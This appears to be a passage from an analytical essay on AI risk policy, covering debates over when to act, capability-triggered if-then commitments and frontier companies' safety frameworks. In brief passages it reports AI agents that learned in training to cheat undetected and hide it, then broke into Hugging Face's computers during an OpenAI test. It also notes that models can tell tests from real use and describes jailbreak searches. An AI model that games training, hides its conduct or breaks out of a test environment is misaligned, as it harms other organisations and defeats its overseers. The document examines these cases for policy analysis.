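In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the pace of development. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he wrote that "warning shots" like this attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that concern about rogue agents had combined with existing public anger about data centres. If she is right, part of the reaction had little to do with the strength of the evidence.

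Many people saw the same warning signs and did not act. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a slowdown and was surprised to find the debate "so filled with doom", Semafor reports. LeCun, as described earlier, attributed the year's hacking incidents to leaky test environments.

Grace's objection therefore refutes the most pessimistic part of Yudkowsky's essay, the suggestion that people will hardly act at all without an alarm. Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs would remain open to dispute has held up well. So has his practical advice, because people who plan to wait until everyone agrees still can't say when they will start.

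People might also be able to build an alarm. A school fire alarm works partly because pupils have practised leaving when it rings. Governments and companies could similarly rehearse their response to a trigger. But someone has to build the alarm and organise the rehearsals before the trigger occurs, so even this answer to Yudkowsky requires starting early.

### Kokotajlo's reply to Etzioni

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, replied to Etzioni in 2020 and did not dispute most of his canaries. He agreed that machines did not yet frame their own learning problems, and guessed they would not within ten years. He also agreed that when they did, human-level AI would probably be very close. He asked why anybody would want to wait until then to start preparing.

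Etzioni chose canaries more demanding than victories at Go. But the more a canary has in common with AGI, the less time it is likely to leave for preparation. His AI doctor would be convincing evidence because it would already have much of what AGI needs. An easier milestone might leave twenty years to prepare, but few people would believe it was a sign of AGI.

In Kokotajlo's comparison with pandemics, mentioned earlier, an imagined speaker uses Etzioni's reasoning to oppose funding disease control before an outbreak. When the new coronavirus appears, the speaker agrees that it is time to fund disease control but still insists that the earlier cuts were right because the canary was alive at the time. But a laboratory cannot test samples in the first week of an outbreak unless somebody trained its staff in the years before.

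Unlike AGI, pandemics have happened many times, so health officials know they will need laboratories, masks and vaccines. Nobody has a comparable list for AGI. The comparison therefore works best for preparation whose value is already clear, such as training inspectors or securing hospital computers. It also gives some support to research. Before 2020, vaccine designers didn't know which virus was coming, but they had studied a related coronavirus, MERS, for years, and what they learned about its spike protein helped them make Covid vaccines quickly.

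Some research also loses value if it arrives late. Suppose LeCun is right that planning systems can have guardrails built in and LLMs cannot. Knowing this would help most while companies are still choosing which kind of system to develop. After they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one design, a finding that another would have been safer may change very little.

### Insurance and Pascal's wager

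Against Etzioni's comparison with Pascal's wager, Kokotajlo points to ordinary precautions such as seat belts and house insurance. The expected loss from a risk is

expected loss = p × L,

where p is the probability and L the size of the loss. In Pascal's wager L is infinite, so it makes no difference how small p is. With a house, both numbers are ordinary. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 400 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $750. A sensible owner might pay that much for insurance, and she would not pay $50,000.

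Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi called the chance of a chain reaction in uranium remote, and explained that he meant about ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

Many experts' estimates for AI are in this range. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century (New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*). Researchers at MIT later surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 above 10%, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. The MIT result is less alarming than it sounds, because losses of $100 billion were enough to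 count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can do that much damage.

These percentages are educated guesses, because there are no past cases of civilisations building AGI to count, as an insurer counts house fires. Someone who puts the chance at zero, as Jensen Huang does, has no reason to take precautions. But the comparison with Pascal's wager fails for anyone who thinks the chance is a few per cent.

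### How much evidence a government should need

Governments usually want more than educated guesses before they pass a law, but the evidence may come too late to use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To find out whether a chatbot helps amateurs carry out dangerous laboratory work, for example, researchers have to recruit volunteers, run a trial for weeks and analyse the results. By the time they publish, the company may have replaced the model with a more capable one. Tests before release are faster, but Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can now tell a test from real use, so a good result may be misleading.

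The report's first edition, in 2025, described two partial solutions. A government can commit in advance to particular measures if new evidence appears, which is the idea behind triggers. Or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The second approach shifts the burden of uncertainty to the developer, which has to wait if it cannot tell whether its model is dangerous.

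Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating is risky. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay rules on their products. The available evidence is also skewed, because AI companies decide how much to disclose about their own systems and a kind of harm that has never happened leaves no data. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell therefore want the first regulations to produce evidence. Their 15 policy goals include registering models, reporting incidents and protecting employees who speak out.

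Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors defend evidence-based policy in the journal *Science* (2025). They want scientific understanding rather than hype to guide AI rules, but they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Both papers would therefore support much the same first steps. They differ more over how much suspicion requests for further proof deserve.

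These first steps avoid most of LeCun's objection that early regulation favours large firms, since even a small laboratory can report an incident. They are also easy to change if they prove useless. Their weakness is that they don't protect anyone while the evidence comes in. If the first conclusive evidence of a danger is a disaster, incident reporting will only record it.

Waiting can also make the eventual law worse. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes how Anthropic's Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, alerted powerful people in Washington to AI's risks. He had long feared that when such a moment came, policymakers would panic and demand much stricter rules than he thinks necessary. Faster, Please's *Regulate AI now—or else?* summarises a related argument by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment that regulation is coming anyway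 and delay will only produce worse policy. People who fear heavy regulation may therefore have reason to support modest rules early.

### Whether restriction should start now

By November 2026, Grace was defending the much stronger claim that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping AI too much (*Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace 2026). She thinks the stakes of over-regulation are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She also thinks a badly designed rule will very often just slow development, which is another form of over-regulation.

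A rough calculation shows how the costs could be so unequal. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a year's delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay then saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075%,

or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Counting future generations would lower the figure further.

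The calculation assumes that the delay makes people safer, but a bad rule might not. It could push development into countries with weaker safeguards, or give a government powers that it later abuses. New Humanist warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny" as democracies reach for emergency powers. Grace's treatment of bad rules is the weakest step in her argument because these harms go beyond slower progress.

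She also thinks that people who stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a man on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. Nuclear power suggests that a stop can last a while. Germany decided to abandon it after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. But other countries kept building reactors, and the knowledge of how they work survived. A worldwide halt to AI would leave no country continuing the work, though the incentive to restart would be enormous.

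At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest AI training runs. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the pause would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would make them more reliable and secure and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

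Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He thinks today's models already count as AGI, so his opposition to a pause has nothing to do with missing abilities. The newsletter Stratechery had made a similar objection more starkly in September, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes with some unease. Its author found the idea of a global regime to regulate intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice", because he thinks that living freely, and not just surviving, matters a lot.

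The surveillance a pause would need depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. The biggest training runs need vast numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could watch those buildings without reading anybody's email, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants but not private homes. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. After several years, a run that once needed a giant data centre might fit in an ordinary one, and inspectors would have to watch many more places. Hodak's objection is therefore fairly weak against a short pause on the largest runs and much stronger against an indefinite one.

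Three Stanford professors agreed at a public debate in September that neither companies nor governments have any real capacity to slow AI down, Infobae reports. This is a good objection to relying on a pause next month, but it is also a reason to start building that capacity, because inspectors need training and governments need time to negotiate access to one another's data centres. People who would rather wait also need this capacity, because their plan depends on developers stopping in time.

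## The case for acting on present systems without expecting AGI soon

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised deep learning for years. Like LeCun, he calls LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Yet in 2023 he signed an open letter that asked developers to stop training more powerful models for six months, and he has called for regulation ever since. He thinks AI is dangerous partly because of the abilities it lacks.

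### Mediocre AI with wide access

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Marcus wrote that he was worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that many people use and that can act on the world through other software. He was not worried in the short run about AGI risk, by which he meant the risk of superintelligent machines that people cannot control. A startup called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. When a chatbot that can only answer questions invents a fact, somebody gets a wrong answer, but the same mistake could leave a thousand people unpaid if a company has connected the chatbot to its payroll.

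Marcus thinks the harm something can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which often depends on its access. For example, an idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. This contradicts premise 2, that harm requires the missing abilities. A system without common sense can do damage if somebody connects it to something important, and this lack makes an accident more likely.

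Marcus also worried about criminals. OpenAI had found that a language model could trick a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned that LLMs would make online fraud faster and more convincing. Marcus thought that terrorism and mass propaganda aided by LLMs might even lead to nuclear war or the release of a pathogen worse than Covid. He didn't know how likely this was, only that the chance was not zero. The argument is much stronger for fraud than for nuclear war, because fraud mainly requires persuasive text and a nuclear war would require many people to make terrible decisions.

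Etzioni had objected that talk of catastrophe distracts from existing problems. When a Google researcher asked Marcus to rank AI against humanity's other problems, Marcus replied that doctors should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

### The fears Marcus rejects

Marcus wants governments to make binding rules. In 2023 he called for a global non-profit to regulate AI (TED's *The urgent risks of runaway AI*). TerraDaily reports that he also told a US Senate hearing that a national or international agency should govern AI. In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives and said self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

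But Marcus doesn't expect extinction. He told AFP in 2023 that the scenarios were "not that concrete", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*. He wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus does not believe machines are trying to take over the world or will do so soon, though he presumes they will be superintelligent eventually. Even then, he writes, somebody has to explain how a motive and a superior intelligence would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen anyone do this well.

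It is fair to demand that of anyone who predicts extinction by a particular date. The demand is less useful against someone who only wants precautions, because they would think a disaster that killed one person in ten was reason enough to take them. Marcus's own account of how chatbots could lead to nuclear war was no more detailed.

He also blames "Doomers" for enriching the companies they fear. He writes that investors put in billions more whenever Doomers say AI will kill everyone, and that the resulting concentration of power is itself dangerous. He offers no evidence that the warnings brought in the money, and investors had other reasons to buy shares in fast-growing companies. He cites "the Pause letter" as an example of the Doomers' talent for publicity, though it appears to be the letter he signed.

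### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of adjustment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would also act on present systems, but they argue from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people can control AI as they have controlled other powerful technologies, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

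They separate three processes that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation, or application, turns those methods into products, such as a program that drafts contracts. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, which may require law firms to reorganise their work and courts to change their rules. Invention can happen very quickly, but there are limits to how fast innovation and diffusion can happen.

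Electricity took a long time to spread in this sense. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, it hardly affected the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but they show how far use can lag behind availability.

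Progress is also slower when mistakes cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects on the economy to take decades for the same reasons, even if benchmark scores keep rising quickly.

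If they are right, AGI is the wrong trigger for government action. One of their essays, listed in *At a glance*, is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They still think thresholds are worth watching, and plan to turn their testing project into an early-warning system for AI agents. But they think crossing a threshold is necessary for a large impact and not always sufficient.

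*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. They still doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI itself. For example, a cleverer AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether the drug harms patients.

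### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow diffusion does not protect people from criminals, because attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). So they too reject premise 2, and their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

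Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords, shows how this differs from controlling the model. An AI model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords. If its developer trains it to refuse, honest shops lose a useful tool, while the fraudster can disguise his request. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training help protect people no matter who or what wrote the email. Kapoor and Narayanan would also have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help finding and repairing their weaknesses to cyberattacks.

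Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find what makes it fail. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding some flaws for years, and anyone can download one. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

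They oppose most nonproliferation measures, their term for attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and, as with a long pause, enforcement would become more intrusive as training got cheaper. If only a few companies could build advanced models, everybody would depend on them, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products.

Their objection is also political. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they would refuse to base a pause on a calculation like the one in the previous section. They also point out that experts' estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude.

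They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations ruled out an impact. The comparison supports research but, like Russell's asteroid, it could also support starting early on a defence.

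Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, although in an earlier post, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they called aligning a "supposedly imminent" AGI a "fanciful goal". In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats are a valid concern and that he is glad people study them. He and Kapoor therefore accept research and preparation, and their opposition is mainly to restriction.

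"AI as Normal Technology" is less convincing when it argues that a system without common sense would never get far enough to cause a catastrophe. According to the essay, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. Yet the essay also describes a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that did well in Epic's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it on real patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

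### Catastrophe without extinction

In the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, two writers who had spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse were also sceptical of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They saw little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but added that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

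They explain the Hugging Face break-in without assuming that the AI agents wanted anything. During training, agents that cheated undetected were rewarded, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment. This explanation is more useful than rebellion because it gives engineers specific problems to fix. It is not much more comforting, since the next model will learn the same habits if its trainers also fail to notice the cheating.

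The writers compare such tests to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to learn how it fails. The comparison is weak because test pilots try to keep any crash away from populated areas, while these agents broke into another company's computers. The break-in also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI had not yet deployed the agents.

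The *Breakthrough Journal* essay also criticises the use of extinction as the standard for AI safety. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. According to the essay, they ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, calls forecasts of AI extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test (Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026). Even if he is right, governments still have to plan for disasters that fall short of extinction.

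### Whether resilience can keep up

The main objection to relying on resilience is that it could take too long. A developer can release a model with new hacking skills in a day, but a country may need years to secure every hospital. Derek Thompson, the journalist Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to in May 2026, argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, so defenders may not know what to prepare for. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, fears that future groups of rogue agents will cover their tracks better and that there may not be another warning as clear (The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

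An episode in October 2026 supports both sides. Truthout reports that the security firm Wiz used AI tools to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the web runs on. Developers quickly released a fix, as Kapoor and Narayanan would hope. But news of the flaws set off a surge of attacks, and four European governments temporarily took official websites offline.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting models would not give defenders enough time. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so they see slow progress on resilience as a reason to speed it up. However, a few months may be valuable to some defenders. Suppose a company withholds a model for six months while it helps others repair the flaws the model has found. A bank that can update its software in three weeks will be ready, but a hospital that needs two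 years to replace its old scanners will not. The delay helps the bank only if someone makes the repairs, which are safer to make while the model is withheld. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think tests before release could give defenders more time.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to work together, which the US federal government is bad at. A president can restrict a handful of companies much more easily. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that policymakers must improve, or they will impose harsher measures that work less well. But a plan that depends on better government would also take time to prepare, possibly a long time.

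### Whether present safeguards will work on stronger systems

Rules designed for Marcus's mediocre AI might fail against more capable systems. For example, a regulator could ban unreliable chatbots from hospital wards, but a system that never made mistakes would pass and could still help someone design a virus. Limits on access would also stop working once a system could get around them.

Marcus replies that LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for future AI that may be even harder to control. He repeated the phrase in December 2025, adding that "you can't really align" LLMs (Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). The argument is persuasive for institutions, because an agency that had investigated a hundred chatbot accidents would already have trained staff and legal powers when a more dangerous system arrived. It is less persuasive for technical methods, which may depend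 on how the later system works.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most resilience measures, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, are useful however AI develops. They admit that others, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a government that reverses its policy can only stop later releases.

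The events of 2026 led them to revise their views on safety. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem "particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they now stress that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. As agents become more capable, they write, people will keep control only by investing in research, in practical tools and in getting companies to use them. This brings them closer to Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo on when to begin work on AI risk.

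They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and propose standards for how AI companies are run as a way to "pace the frontier". Liability gives a company reason to prevent damage it could afford to pay for, such as a break-in at another firm, but a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this problem in 2025, writing that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had also brought down civilisation.

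## The case for triggers set by dangerous capabilities

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards work. The aim is to prevent damage, whereas liability takes effect only after it has occurred.

The trigger is something the model could help a person do, or could do by itself, whether or not it thinks like a person. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pictures future systems as remote workers that can hold a conversation, write code, make plans and use the internet, but cannot do anything that needs a body. Such a worker could break into a water company's computers or coach an amateur through a difficult laboratory procedure, even though it could not load LeCun's dishwasher. People who favour these triggers therefore reject premise 2, that harm requires the missing abilities.

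People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree to require safeguards if AI develops a dangerous ability. Karnofsky offers this approach as a compromise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone who expects the ability next year can expect safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never come can expect that little beyond testing will be required. LeCun could accept such a commitment for LLMs without changing his mind about them.

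The news site Transformer credits the idea to, among others, Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, the British government and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Karnofsky is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies might prefer rules that apply only once a model is dangerous.

### What makes a good trigger

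Karnofsky calls these triggers tripwires and proposes five criteria for choosing them. Each needs a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm. The safeguards must be difficult to build, since a company can adopt an easy one straight away. He also looks for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion without those safeguards, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the ability must be clear enough to guide the design of a test, and the ability must be one that could emerge fairly soon.

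A model's ability to help with fraud could be harmful and still fail these criteria. If a model made fraud much easier, banks would respond to the first cases by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same model, and the losses might never reach $10 billion. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on this kind of adjustment for most risks, but Karnofsky wants triggers for abilities that could do enormous damage before anyone adjusts.

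He suggests six abilities:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe
- helping a state with moderate resources to use far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much cheaper for each mind changed
- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
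- finding or exploiting valuable, unknown software flaws at a dramatically faster rate
- doing the work of top AI researchers, or speeding up AI progress dramatically by some other means

Karnofsky thought the case for the two hacking triggers was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread across the world's corporate networks, cost about $10 billion, but many years pass without anything similar. Even so, hacking was the first area in which OpenAI placed a model at its highest danger level, as the company announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026.

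Persuasion is the most disputed item. OpenAI dropped it from its list in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that society would have to deal with much of the problem. Google DeepMind and the European Union's code of practice both include harmful manipulation. A criterion stated in dollars doesn't settle the dispute, because the harm from a chatbot swinging an election is hard to value in money.

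### One commitment from start to finish

A company making a commitment about biological weapons must start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how AI would help them. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would offer that expertise to anyone who asked. The danger also depends on things outside the AI model. If the firms that make DNA to order refused dangerous orders, good advice might not be enough to make a weapon.

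The company then has to say how much help is too much. Karnofsky suggests imagining a college-educated person who has about $50,000 and six months to spend but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

Nobody can run that experiment for real. Researchers can recruit volunteers, give half of them the model, and ask everyone to complete laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but use a harmless organism. Karnofsky calls the most demanding test that a company could feasibly run a "limit eval". Suppose that 30 volunteers use the model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of this result would be

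0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%,

so the company could be fairly confident that the rate is lower. With only ten volunteers, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and the same result would mean very little.

Since such trials are slow and expensive, companies start with easier tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed. A model that does badly on these would probably do badly in the laboratory trial too. If a model does well, the company needs a harder test to find out whether it is dangerous.

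The company also needs a margin for what its tests miss. A model that fails today may succeed next month, after someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to better tools. The margin must leave time to build the safeguards as well. If the company tests its models at regular intervals, the alarm has to be set so that

margin ≥ time between tests + preparation time.

A company that tests every three months and needs nine months to build its safeguards must set its trigger at a level of ability that comes at least a year before the dangerous one. It has to forecast its own progress to find that level, but it can avoid relying on the forecast by starting on the safeguards early. For example, in June 2025 OpenAI described how it was strengthening its biological safeguards as its models approached the threshold.

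The two most important safeguards here are those that keep users from getting the dangerous advice and those that keep thieves from getting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. To check the first safeguard, companies pay people to look for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past the model's restrictions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company built to search for them. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders who had attacked its biological weapons filters for rewards between April and September 2026, and judged that the system had met the company's own goal of at least matching them.

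If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must not release the model. Karnofsky adds that a company unable to protect the weights should not even store them, so it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared. This is the most expensive part of the promise, and the one a company will most want to reinterpret when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so holding back a release would not have prevented the break-in. A company has to run a model to find out what it can do, so some safeguards must be working before dangerous-capability tests begin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet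 access.

### What three companies have promised

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out the safeguards required at each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place, a promise it has since weakened. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the measures the company plans to take itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes to the company's thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

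OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards working before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards working during development. Google DeepMind (2025) requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

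| Domain | Company and level | Threshold, shortened | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before public release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
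| | Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training make known weapons; a higher threshold covers new ones | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, plus measures it recommends for the industry |
| | Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Protection against theft; safety case before public release |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
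| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Stop further development, as for biology |
| | Anthropic | No separate threshold | None tied to a threshold |
| | Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Protection against theft; safety case before public release |
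| AI research | OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research | Stop further development, as for biology |
| | Anthropic | Automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of leading research teams | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, plus measures it recommends for the industry |
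| | Google DeepMind | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it, or automates a research team at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft; safety case also before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's response at the Critical level looks the strictest, but it lasts only until OpenAI specifies the safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for leaving those safeguards undecided. If a company waits until it has a Critical model to decide what would make it safe, it has to decide when delay is most expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

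Anthropic's division has a different weakness. The strongest measures on its list may never take effect if competitors and governments ignore them, though Anthropic is honest that one company cannot make the whole industry safe.

### What the law adds

Laws have begun to turn these promises into duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how they set their thresholds. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law sets the thresholds, so a company can easily comply by writing a weak framework.

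The European Union's code of practice goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must define levels of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over a model. They must also leave a safety margin, estimate when they expect to reach the next level, and keep a model off the market if its risks are unacceptable. The estimate is particularly useful to governments because it gives them a date to prepare for.

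The company's definition of a catastrophe can also differ from the law's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers only harm on a much larger scale, in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the damage costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the first document but not the second.

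### Why AI research is on the list

The reason to treat the ability to do AI research as a trigger is that it could bring all the other dangers closer, even though the research itself does not hurt anyone. Karnofsky thinks the leading research teams probably have no more than a few hundred people each. A company whose model could do their jobs might be able to run enough copies to match hundreds of thousands of researchers.

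Suppose that, at the present pace, a model that can help hackers arrives two years before one that can help amateurs make biological weapons. A government that starts work on biological defences when it sees the first model will have 24 months. If automated research makes progress five times as fast, it will have

24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 months.

Some preparation would speed up too, because the same models could help repair software. But a government would still need time to pass a law, and a vaccine factory would still take years to build.

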